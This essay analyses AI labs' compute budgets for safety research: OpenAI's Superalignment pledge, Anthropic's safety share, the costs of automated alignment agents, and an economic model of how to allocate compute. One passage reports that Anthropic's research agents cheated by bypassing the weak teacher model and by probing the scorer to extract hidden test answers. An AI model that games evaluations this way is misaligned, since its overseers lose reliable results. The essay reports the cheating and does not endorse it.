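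There is even less information about staff. The index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, which suggests that its safety share is very low. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards by the end of November. It was then moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. These numbers don't show what share of staff works on safety, because they come without the size of the technical staff or of the teams that people joined. They also use a broad definition of safety that includes security.

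Even a complete staff count would be a poor measure of how much compute goes to safety. A few people can run a training job that uses most of a lab's chips, while an interpretability team of the same size may need very few. When an engineer moves from pre-training to interpretability, the chips they used may well stay with pre-training. The transfers do suggest that Anthropic's safety effort has grown since July, so the 6% may already be out of date.

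## What became of earlier promises of a fixed safety share?

OpenAI made the best-known promise of a fixed safety share on July 5, 2023, when it started a team called Superalignment and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) describes their plan to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI was therefore promising compute for automated safety research well before it had agents that could do such work.

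OpenAI stated the promise twice in that post. It first wrote that it was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". It later dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, called the new team its chief bet in basic research, and said it expected many other teams to contribute. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

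### Twenty percent of the 2023 stock

Leike's remark left out the words "secured to date", and some of the press left out part of the phrase. The South China Morning Post wrote that OpenAI would devote 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years". The full wording limits the promise to 20% of what OpenAI had in July 2023, perhaps including chips it had ordered but not yet received, whereas without those words the promise seems to cover 20% of everything OpenAI would go on to buy.

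The team didn't know how to calculate the 20%. One person familiar with its work said the figure might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Fortune).

The table assumes that the 2023 stock supplies 100 units of compute a year and that OpenAI's total compute triples every year, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of its recent growth. It shows the units that safety would receive, with safety's share of that year's total in brackets.

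| What OpenAI might have meant | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute as it grows | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |
| 20 units every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| 5 units every year | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
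| *Total compute* | *100* | *300* | *900* | *2,700* | *4,000* |

Under the most generous interpretation, safety would get 40 times as much compute as under the least generous. If OpenAI owed only 20 units over the whole period, it could provide none for three years and then deliver all 20 with less than three days' worth of its fourth-year compute. Slower growth would reduce the effect. If total compute doubled each year instead, 20 units would fall from 20% of the first year's total to 2.5% of the fourth year's.

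Promising a fixed amount of compute has some merit. In 2023 OpenAI couldn't know how fast it would grow, and it could be sure only of the compute it had already secured. A fixed amount also allows as much computation in the fourth year as in the first. But a safety team usually wants to study current models, and those grow too. If the compute needed for an experiment on a frontier model triples every year, a team with enough for 27 experiments in the first year has enough for only one in the fourth.

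The promise was also for a share of all compute. If a lab uses half of its compute for research, a fifth of the total equals 40% of its research compute, compared with the 6% that Anthropic reported for a week in July 2026.

### What the team received

The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the group, which had numbered about 25 people, and reassigned its remaining members. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

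Kahn also describes how this happened. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, and researchers who needed more chips between budgets could ask for "flex" compute. Executives routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, the problem Anthropic later gave to its agents, but the team lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas.

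Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his request for comment, but Leike wrote publicly after he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Sutskever stopped working with the team after that November, which left it with nobody influential enough to argue for its chips. A public promise apparently had little effect on the quarterly budget unless a senior person insisted on it.

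OpenAI refused the 25-person team's requests for compute while the team was still far below a fifth of the company's total, so a lack of ideas did not keep its share down. Perhaps 25 people could not have used the full fifth.

In April 2026, an investigation by The New Yorker found that the team had received only about 1 to 2% of the company's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. If that percentage is a share of chips, the team's share of computing capacity was probably even smaller. For example, a team with 2% of the chips, each a third as fast as the rest, has only about 0.7% of the capacity. A promise of compute "secured to date" makes it more likely that a team will get old hardware, because the chips a company already has will soon be its oldest.

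Whether a 1 to 2% share broke the promise depends on what OpenAI meant. If OpenAI owed the team 20 units in the first year, that share is far too little. If it owed 5 units a year, the answer depends on the date of the measurement, because growth in OpenAI's total compute would by itself have cut the share from 5% to 1.7% by the second year. If it could leave most of the compute to the end, it still has until July 2027 to provide it. Outsiders can't prove that OpenAI broke its literal promise, but the team didn't get the support most people would have expected from the announcement.

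### How the promise widened

In a letter on July 22, 2024, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honor its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked what steps it would take to do so or, if it did not plan to, for the actual percentage.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company would uphold its promise over multiple years, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. He added that OpenAI had always intended the compute for safety efforts across the company, not just one team. Altman repeated this the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced, committing at least 20% of compute to "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither NDTV's account of the letter nor Altman's post includes a figure for the compute safety was getting.

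The 2023 announcement partly supports OpenAI's account, since OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute. But it expected them to contribute to superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, bias and disinformation. If that existing work counts toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet part of its promise with work it was already doing.

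The broader wording also covers uses of compute other than research. In August 2026 OpenAI said its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers, according to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). If the monitoring covered everything OpenAI does, it would use 20 of every 120 units of compute, or 17% of the total. A company that counted monitoring as a "safety effort" could therefore nearly reach 20% without running any safety experiments. Nothing suggests that OpenAI counts monitoring this way, but Altman's wording would allow it.

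Meanwhile, public discussion of the pledge no longer included its limit to compute secured by July 2023. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported in August 2024 that Altman had reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources. Within thirteen months, the promise had come to sound larger than it was, and more kinds of work could count toward it.

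### A third of the research budget

The day before Kahn's article appeared, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, in which Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked major technology companies and public funders to make a much larger commitment by spending at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The 25 authors include leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, as well as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They had made the same demand in an earlier version of the paper, which The Decoder covered.

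A third of a budget grows with the budget, so it avoids the dilution that weakened OpenAI's promise. However, a budget includes salaries as well as chips. A lab that spends 70% of its budget on research compute and 30% on researchers could reach a third by giving safety half of its spending on researchers but only about a quarter of its spending on compute. Eligible work includes interpretability, robustness and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also reducing bias and building defenses against AI-enabled attacks, so alignment research might get a fairly small part of the third.

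Bengio and colleagues give little support for the figure of one third. They cite the stakes and an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety, but they don't estimate how much research the problems need or what a third would achieve. They call the amount comparable to funding for capabilities, but the comparison is loose because capabilities would get twice as much if they received the rest. Their better argument is that making models larger probably won't solve safety problems, so labs need to fund separate research. That supports a larger share than labs seem to give safety now, but it doesn't show that the share should be a third.

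Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had accused Bengio, Hinton and Russell of giving large companies ammunition to demand regulation that would slow open-source AI. He also thought people overestimated how capable, and therefore how risky, current systems were. If he was right about that, a third would be far too much. People disagree about the share mostly because they disagree about how large the risk is.

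In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, someone posting as ptd (2026) asks labs to commit 25% of their compute to safety once their models reach 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and more as capabilities increase. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25% comes from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20 to 30% of capital costs. The analogy is weak because nuclear engineers mostly pay for protections they already know how to build, whereas much of a safety research budget goes to finding out what works. ptd concedes that 25% would not be enough and defends it as a precedent that labs might accept.

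### Commitments since 2024

No lab appears to have promised a fixed share of its compute to safety in 2025 or 2026. Labs have instead described what they were doing at the time. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published in Time, reported that OpenAI paused some frontier training in August 2026 and moved resources toward safety. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company had shifted 5 to 10% of its compute from training new models to safety work. That figure comes from HeadTopics' *Anthropic and OpenAI Redirect Resources to AI Safety Amid Revenue Losses*, a summary of another outlet's article.

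If Chen meant 5 to 10% of all compute, and about half of OpenAI's compute goes to research, the shift would amount to 10 to 20% of research compute, which would be a big change. But the summary doesn't include how much compute safety received before, what work counts as safety or how long the change will last. OpenAI could reverse it at the next quarterly budget without breaking its word.

Anthropic's 6% is a measurement too, and the company does not appear to have promised to keep the share at that level or raise it. Its recent commitments concern weeks of delay and numbers of staff. Its one promise that resembles a rising share concerns its equity. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good. The fund would receive another 2%, at the board's discretion, for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, according to The Straits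 Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. OpenAI's 2023 promise had no growth rule of this sort. Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline, so outsiders couldn't work out when the next 2% would be due.

### What a checkable promise must state

OpenAI's promise left out nearly all the details an outsider would need to check whether the company kept it. The table compares it with a hypothetical promise of 10% of research compute.

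| Term | OpenAI's promise in 2023 | A promise that outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Denominator | Compute "secured to date", size unstated | All research compute, adjusted for chip speed |
| Period | Four years, with no yearly minimum | Every quarter |
| Growth rule | None | 10% of the current total, however large it becomes |
| Definition of safety | Superintelligence alignment; in 2024, all safety efforts | Research mainly meant to improve safety, excluding monitoring and security |
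| Recipient | A new team, with contributions from many others | Named teams that decide how to use the compute |
| Who reports | Unstated | An outside evaluator who can see the records of computing jobs |

The growth rule has the largest effect over time. If the lab's total compute triples each year from 100 units and half goes to research, 10 percent of research compute is 5 units in the first year, the same as under the version of OpenAI's promise that provides 5 units a year. By the fourth year, 10 percent of research compute is 135 units, while that version still provides 5.

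A fair objection to a fixed percentage is that nobody knows in advance how much compute safety research will be able to use well. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) tests several constant-share rules in an economic model and finds that committing before the safety technology is known has little downside, unless safety work also advances capability. That exception matters because such spillover is common, and the result also depends on how well the model represents a real lab. Still, it weakens the case for waiting to set a share until the research agenda is settled.

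Quarterly reporting would reveal a shortfall within months, whereas OpenAI's four-year period allowed it to put off most of the work. However, a safety team might spend three months preparing an experiment and then need a large amount of compute for two weeks. The lab could let the team carry unused compute into the next quarter or two, as long as the promise sets an expiry date for it. Otherwise it could pile up until the last year, when it would be a trivial part of the total.

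Naming the recipients prevents the dispute that followed OpenAI's promise, but a team also needs authority over its allotment. Otherwise executives can withhold the promised compute by refusing each request. The lab also has to keep its definition of safety fixed for the life of the promise, or publish the old and new versions side by side, so that readers can tell a real increase from a relabeled project. A compulsory minimum of the kind proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would need the same terms.

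In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and they can see some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic also plans to bring in outside evaluators, which may make it the first lab whose safety share an outside party has confirmed.

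## What does a lab give up when its agents do safety research?

When OpenAI's executives refused the Superalignment team's requests for chips, they presumably had other uses in mind for them. A lab that grants such a request gives up those other uses, which may be worth almost nothing on a night when demand is low and a great deal in a week when customers are waiting.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that each of its safety agents used roughly $4 worth of tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, per hour. That figure is apparently the *list price*, which is what a customer would pay for the same tokens. The *hardware cost* is much lower. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for the compute that served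 its customers. If an agent's tokens cost as much to produce as an average customer's, the hardware cost is about 60 cents an hour. Neither the list price nor the hardware cost is necessarily the opportunity cost.

### When each measure applies

Safety research displaces no other work if it runs on chips that would otherwise sit idle. The lab pays for those chips anyway, so another hour of work costs some electricity at most. The hardware cost matters earlier, when a lab decides how many chips to order. A lab that wants more safety research without taking chips from anyone else has to budget about 60 cents for each of these agent-hours.

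Spare capacity at night usually has some value, because somebody might buy it. Sacra's company profile *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic discounts batch jobs, which customers submit when they can wait for the answer. A lab that uses its quiet hours for safety loses at most those discounted sales if its capability researchers have no experiments ready to run. If they do, the capacity isn't spare. Automated research also fits well into quiet hours. Chen and colleagues' agents started a fresh session for every attempt, kept their notes in a file and trained each model for about half an hour, so a lab could stop them when customers came back and lose very little work.

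When paying customers are waiting, the list price is a fair first estimate of what a lab loses by using the compute for safety research. Anthropic wouldn't keep all of the $4 list price, because partner fees and marketing take about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue. But it pays for the chips whether or not it makes the sale, so losing the sale costs it between $3.24 and $4, plus any later business the customer takes to a rival.

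| Situation | What the agent-hour displaces | Cost to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chips paid for and idle | Nothing | Electricity at most |
| Lab orders extra chips for safety | The money for the chips | About $0.60 |
| Quiet hours | Batch work, here assumed to sell at half price | Up to $2 |
| Customers waiting | A sale at list price | $3.24 to $4 |
| Researchers waiting too | A capability experiment | No market price |

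A lab can limit its losses by renting more chips. Even if short-term capacity cost twice as much as its other capacity, Anthropic could replace the hour of chip time for about $1.20 and still make the $4 sale, so the safety research would have cost it about $1.20. The cost rises to the full value of the sale only when the lab can't find suitable chips at short notice.

### How margins changed the price of safety

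Anthropic would lose much more revenue by moving compute from paying customers to safety research now than it would have in 2024. That year its gross margin, the share of revenue left after server costs, was minus 94%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap*. Each dollar spent on serving customers brought in only about 52 cents, so moving chips to safety would have lost Anthropic less in sales than it was paying for the chips. Tom's Hardware's figures imply that the same dollar brought in $1.14 in the first half of 2025 and $6.84 a year later, a sixfold increase. Anthropic had expected its margin to reach 77% by 2028, and it seems to have passed that mark two years early.

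These are averages, and the next customer may well be worth less than the average one. A chip shortage can also raise the margin, since a lab that can't serve everyone can serve its most profitable customers first. There is no equivalent figure for OpenAI. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.07 billion and its costs as $34 billion, from accounts that became public through the press rather than a filing. Those costs cover the whole business, so they don't show OpenAI's margin on running models for customers.

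### What $18,000 bought in April

The best-documented case of what a lab gives up for automated safety research is an Anthropic experiment in which agents tried to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum and a server that scored its attempts. The weak "teacher" had half a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and the strong "student" had four billion, both tiny by frontier standards. In five days, the agents closed 97% of the performance gap between the two models, compared with the human researchers' 23%.

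The $18,000 covers both tokens and model training, and comes to about $22 for each of the 800 agent-hours. The human effort probably cost a similar amount. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues later paid researchers, two people working seven eight-hour days would have cost $16,800 before compute. The agents therefore made much more progress for roughly the same money.

For $18,000, the agents achieved a nearly perfect score on a small problem, but the gains from their methods varied in other tests. Their best method recovered 94% of the gap on unseen mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems, while the second best made coding performance worse. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried one of the stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect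 that they applied the method poorly, and they tested only one.

Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, bypassing the teacher. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but nobody on the team had predicted them, so people have to spend time looking for new kinds of cheating.

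### From nine agents to 30,000

If the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform ran for a year at April's rate, they would work 263 million hours and cost about $5.9 billion. If safety's part of that cost matched its 12% share of AI-driven research compute, it would be about $0.7 billion.

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year at that pace. All the agents would cost about 9% of that annual revenue, and the safety agents alone about 1%.

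These totals are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The count of agents includes those that are waiting, and the 12% is a share of compute, not of agents. The $22 rate comes from experiments on models small enough to train in under two hours, and experiments on frontier models could cost far more. Token prices also depend on the model. Claude Fable 5.1 costs two and a half times as much per token as Opus 5.5, which costs twice as much as Sonnet 5.5. The totals fall to about $1.1 billion and $0.13 billion at the August study's rate of $4 an hour, which excludes the cost of experiments.

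By a very rough estimate, the compute for all of Anthropic's safety research, including work that people direct themselves, cost $400 million in the third quarter, or 2.4% of revenue. If Anthropic had used the same chips to serve paying customers and earned $6.84 for each dollar of compute, it would have taken in another $2.7 billion, or 16% of its revenue for the quarter. This assumes that Anthropic could have found that many more customers at the same prices and that the chips were suitable for serving them. If both are true, safety research cost Anthropic several times more than its accounts show.

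### Cheaper agents and harder questions

In their August study, Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a broader task, which was to train ten kinds of misbehavior out of a small model, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The agents were not allowed to copy the behavior of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected any method that clearly made the small model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

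The agents' inference cost $4 an hour, or at most $960 per problem. A human researcher had up to eight hours per proposal at $150 an hour, so a single proposal could cost $1,200. Each attempt by the agents also used half an hour of training on an Nvidia H200 chip. With roughly 150 attempts per problem, that adds about 75 chip-hours, or $300 if a chip-hour costs $4. Evaluations added to the bill, but the research was still very cheap.

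Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between each model's starting score and a perfect one. On deception they averaged 85%, compared with 20% for proposals from six researchers. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The comparison with humans is unfair, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the agents could revise their methods while the 28 researchers had to submit theirs untested. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also makes the agents look better than they are.

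A second trial came closer to a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training, and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The best method needed just over 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic calls it about 15,000 times more efficient than its usual procedure. This could save a lot of work on future models, but the trial covered only the same ten problems, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning.

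All ten problems had public tests that an agent could try to pass. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is vaguer and hard for people to check, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. If so, a thousand cheap agent-hours might improve safety less than ten expensive ones, and might even make a lab overconfident.

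Checking the agents' work also takes researchers away from other projects. A researcher paid $150 an hour to supervise seven agents costs about as much as the agents do at April's rate. Wen and colleagues write that they have many more promising research directions than people to pursue them. Agents can free those people for vaguer questions by working on problems with a reliable score, but putting more agents on the vaguer questions may only give the same few people more results to check.

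### Does a queue of customers show that research is worth more?

Anthropic keeps chips in research while paying customers wait. An economist might conclude that it values the research more than the lost sales, because otherwise it would move chips to customers until the last chip moved was worth the same in either use. The same argument applies to safety research, since Anthropic could have given those chips to customers too.

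Long contracts complicate this, because a lab that ordered chips for a training run and then delayed the run might keep them in research only because they serve customers badly. Gan notes that Anthropic warns in its filing that it may end up with leased infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs. But Anthropic also paid extra for short-term compute in the third quarter. If its research chips could have done the same work, it chose to pay the premium rather than interrupt its research, which is stronger evidence than the queue alone.

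Anthropic also spent up to $640 million in the first half of 2026 on people who use Claude for free. Safety research would have cost about $360 million over the same months if it took 6% of the estimated minimum for training, research and internal use. By the economist's reasoning, Anthropic values its free users more than the customers it turned away. That is quite possible, since free users may pay later or recommend Claude at work, but then today's sales are a poor measure of what Anthropic is trying to maximize. Its price cuts also suggest this, because a company with more demand than it can serve would normally raise prices. Anthropic estimates that the cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

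The queue of customers waiting for Anthropic's compute may also be getting shorter. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* suggests that demand for Claude may be close to saturation. If so, using chips for research would displace fewer sales. Mowshowitz instead attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's, and expects growth to recover with Opus 5.5. Sacra's estimate that annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October fits that view better. If customers do leave when a lab's models fall behind, even a company that cared only about profit would let some customers wait so that it could use chips to improve its models.

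Investors have reason to want both research that improves future products and research that makes money soon. Some value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, which is around 19 times Sacra's estimate of annualized revenue. Current sales alone would hardly justify that price, so these investors have reason to want research that leads to better products. But Anthropic also has to pay $69.8 billion on its compute commitments within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace, and customers have contractually promised it only $13.8 billion in future revenue. It has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can afford to lose some sales for now. Investors who worry about those bills would still prefer research that makes money soon, which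 much safety research doesn't. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the filing, which would make sense if it expects shareholders to object.

The queue is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic values research as a whole, but weak evidence of how much it values safety research. A 6% share could reflect a careful judgment that the last safety experiment is worth more than a sale, or a budget that nobody has revisited.

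### What safety research earns back

A lab recovers some of the cost as revenue, because several of the problems in the August study are also product defects. A company will hesitate to let an agent read its email if a stranger can give the agent new orders by sending a message, and a lawyer has little use for a model that invents claims its source doesn't support. Fixing such faults should make agents easier to sell, although nobody appears to have measured by how much. Other safety measures reduce sales. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5 to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 to $2.3 billion, which it loses if it enforces its rules.

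Preventing one serious incident could be worth more than the safety research costs. Anthropic took in about $184 million a day in the third quarter. The quarter's safety research would pay for itself by preventing a little over two days of lost sales if measured by hardware cost, or about fifteen days if measured by the sales it may have displaced. An incident that led a government to restrict a model, or large customers to leave, could easily cost more than fifteen days of sales.

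Showing that safety compute prevents incidents is much harder. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic found that its pre-release tests had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It also found that biased reasoning had decreased across successive models, and suspects that better training environments were responsible. If so, that is some evidence that alignment work helps, but the tests that gave no warning were safety work too.

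Safety research can also earn a lab money by improving its models' capabilities. Anthropic suggests that better methods for supervising strong models could help train agents to judge work with no clear score, such as whether a research project is well planned. Customers would pay for agents with better judgment, and capability researchers would use them too. The lab would get a financial return on its safety research, but capabilities would also advance faster, which is a drawback for anyone who wants them to advance more slowly.

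A lab also can't keep all the benefits of safety research for itself. Anthropic published the code for both experiments, so its rivals can use the methods without paying for the 800 hours. Anthropic also warns investors that liabilities from a catastrophe could exceed its insurance, and much of the harm would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. A lab that funds safety research only while the returns to its own business cover the cost will therefore do less of it than the public would want.

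## Should extra safety compute come from customers or from capability research?

A lab that wants to do more safety research with the chips it has must take compute from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately but doesn't delay better models. Taking it from capability research leaves current service unchanged but delays better models, which gives safety researchers more time to work before those models arrive.

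Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research in a model of a single lab during the takeoff period. A regulator divides the lab's compute to minimize the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator can take only a set amount of service away from customers and can't delay any level of capability by more than twelve months. The model has no prices, so it measures the burden on customers as lost service and doesn't count the lab's lost revenue as a cost.

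The paper is a single-author preprint. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to help derive the algebra and write the simulation code, and checked the output. Readers can verify the simpler results by hand, but the allocations reported as best come from a numerical search that might have missed better ones.

### Why halving research costs only four months

Let $x$ be the share of compute that goes to capability research, $s$ the share that goes to safety research and $i$ the share that serves customers. Together they make up all of the lab's compute:

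$$x+s+i=1$$

Total compute, $K$, doubles every six months. Capability, $F$, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. It grows at the rate

$$\dot F=\phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

Here $xK$ is the compute used for capability research, and $\phi(F)$ is the help researchers get from their own models. This help grows tenfold over the takeoff period. The exponent $\varepsilon$ determines how strongly the pace responds to compute. Gan sets it to one half, so a lab that halves its research compute advances at 71% of its former pace.

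The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, and at these shares the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Cutting research from 50% to 25% would slow progress to 71% of its original pace. The delay would be less than the 7.5 months that the slower pace alone implies (a takeoff of 25.5 months), because the lab's total compute keeps growing and it would have more chips by the time it reached the later stages.

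With $\varepsilon$ at one half, the growth in compute by itself doubles the research pace every twelve months. The research a lab has accumulated by month $t$ is then proportional to $2^{t/12}-1$, which equals 1.83 at month 18. A lab working at 71% of the pace has to continue until

$$2^{t/12}-1=\frac{1.83}{\sqrt{1/2}}\approx 2.59$$

This happens at $t = 22.1$, so halving the research share delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months. The term $\phi(F)$ drops out because it depends on the capability the lab has reached, not the date, so the lab needs the same total research at either speed. If the pace were proportional to compute ($\varepsilon = 1$), the same cut would cause a 5.4-month delay.

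### What safety compute buys

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, $S$, which grows at the rate

$$\dot S=\sigma\left(\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}\right)$$

The first term in the bracket represents learning that needs no compute of its own, such as what a lab learns by studying models it has already released. The second term grows with the square root of the safety share. At the starting share of 5%, the bracket equals 1. At 10% it equals $\frac12+\frac12\sqrt{2}$, or 1.21, so doubling the safety share raises the rate of learning by only about a fifth. Raising the rate by half would take four times as much safety compute as at the start.

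Knowledge reduces the hazard, $\lambda$, which is the chance of a catastrophe per month if none has happened yet:

$$\lambda=\left[h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

The term $h(F)$ is the risk from having a model of capability $F$ in use, and it builds up for as long as the lab stays at that level. $k(F)$ is the risk from each gain in capability, since training a stronger model is dangerous however long it takes. The total hazard over the takeoff period is $H$, and the probability of a catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$.

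Gan sets $\sigma$ at 0.086 a month. Each month of work therefore lowers the hazard at any given capability by about 8% at a 5% safety share, and by about 10% at a 10% share. This small monthly difference builds up over a year and a half.

Slowing capability research gives safety knowledge more time to grow before each new capability level arrives, but it also exposes people to each level for longer. With Gan's numbers, the gain from extra time is more than five times as large as the harm from extra exposure. If safety research were only a tenth as productive, the harm would be larger than the gain. If it produced no knowledge at all, moving compute to it from capability research would raise the risk of a catastrophe, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous models. Taking compute from capability research is therefore a good way to expand safety research only if safety research works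 reasonably well.

### The two allocations

The value of service to customers, $b$, depends on how much compute they get and how good the models are:

$$b=e^{-rt}\sqrt{e^{\mu F}\,iK}$$

Model quality, $e^{\mu F}$, rises tenfold over the takeoff period, and $r$ discounts future service by 3% a year. Because of the square root, each additional chip is worth less to customers than the one before. Cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% reduces their compute by 22% but the value of their service by only 11.5%, which is the largest loss the regulator may impose on them in the main comparison.

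| Policy | Research | Safety | Customers | Delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares | 50% | 5% | 45% | None | 75% |
| Customers pay | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | None | 57.7% |
| Research pays, if freed chips can't serve customers | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 1.2 months | 54.8% |

Taking the extra compute from customers nearly triples safety's share, but the lab learns about safety only 36% faster. By month 18, its safety knowledge still removes 88% of the hazard instead of 79%. Taking the same total amount from customers, but more of it early on, would lower the chance of a catastrophe further, to about 51%.

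When the extra safety compute comes from capability research, safety gets slightly less compute but has five more weeks to use it. Customers keep their 45% share but lose 11.5% of the value of their service, because better models reach them later.

The research-funded policy has the lower risk only if what happens to the research chips after the takeoff meets the condition in the table.

### What happens to the research chips afterwards

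In Gan's model, capability stops growing at an endpoint, after which the lab no longer needs capability research. If the chips used for that research can serve customers right away, the customer share of compute rises from 45% to 95%. Each month of delay then postpones a large improvement in service, so customers lose a lot when research slows. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, the customer share stays at 45% and customers lose much less by waiting.

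The table below shows what happens when the lab starts from the customer-funded policy and moves one more percentage point of compute into safety. Services are in the model's own units.

| Source of the extra point | Hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Research, if freed chips can serve customers | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
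| Research, if they can't | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking a point of compute from capability research always removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because it also gains time. But it hurts customers much more if they are waiting for the research chips.

Taking extra safety compute from customers loses as much value as taking it from capability research when customers would receive 63.5% of compute after the takeoff. If customers would receive more than that, the extra compute should come from their current share, because finishing on time is worth so much to them. If they would receive less, some should come from capability research too.

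Handing the chips over to customers gradually makes delay more harmful if the handover begins when the takeoff ends. Each month of delay then pushes back every later stage of the handover by a month, and those stages involve more compute because the total keeps growing. Delay becomes less harmful if customers' ability to use more compute grows on a fixed schedule, whatever the lab does. In that case, Gan finds that capability research should contribute some of the extra safety compute if customers need more than about four and a half years from the start of the takeoff before they can use all of the lab's chips.

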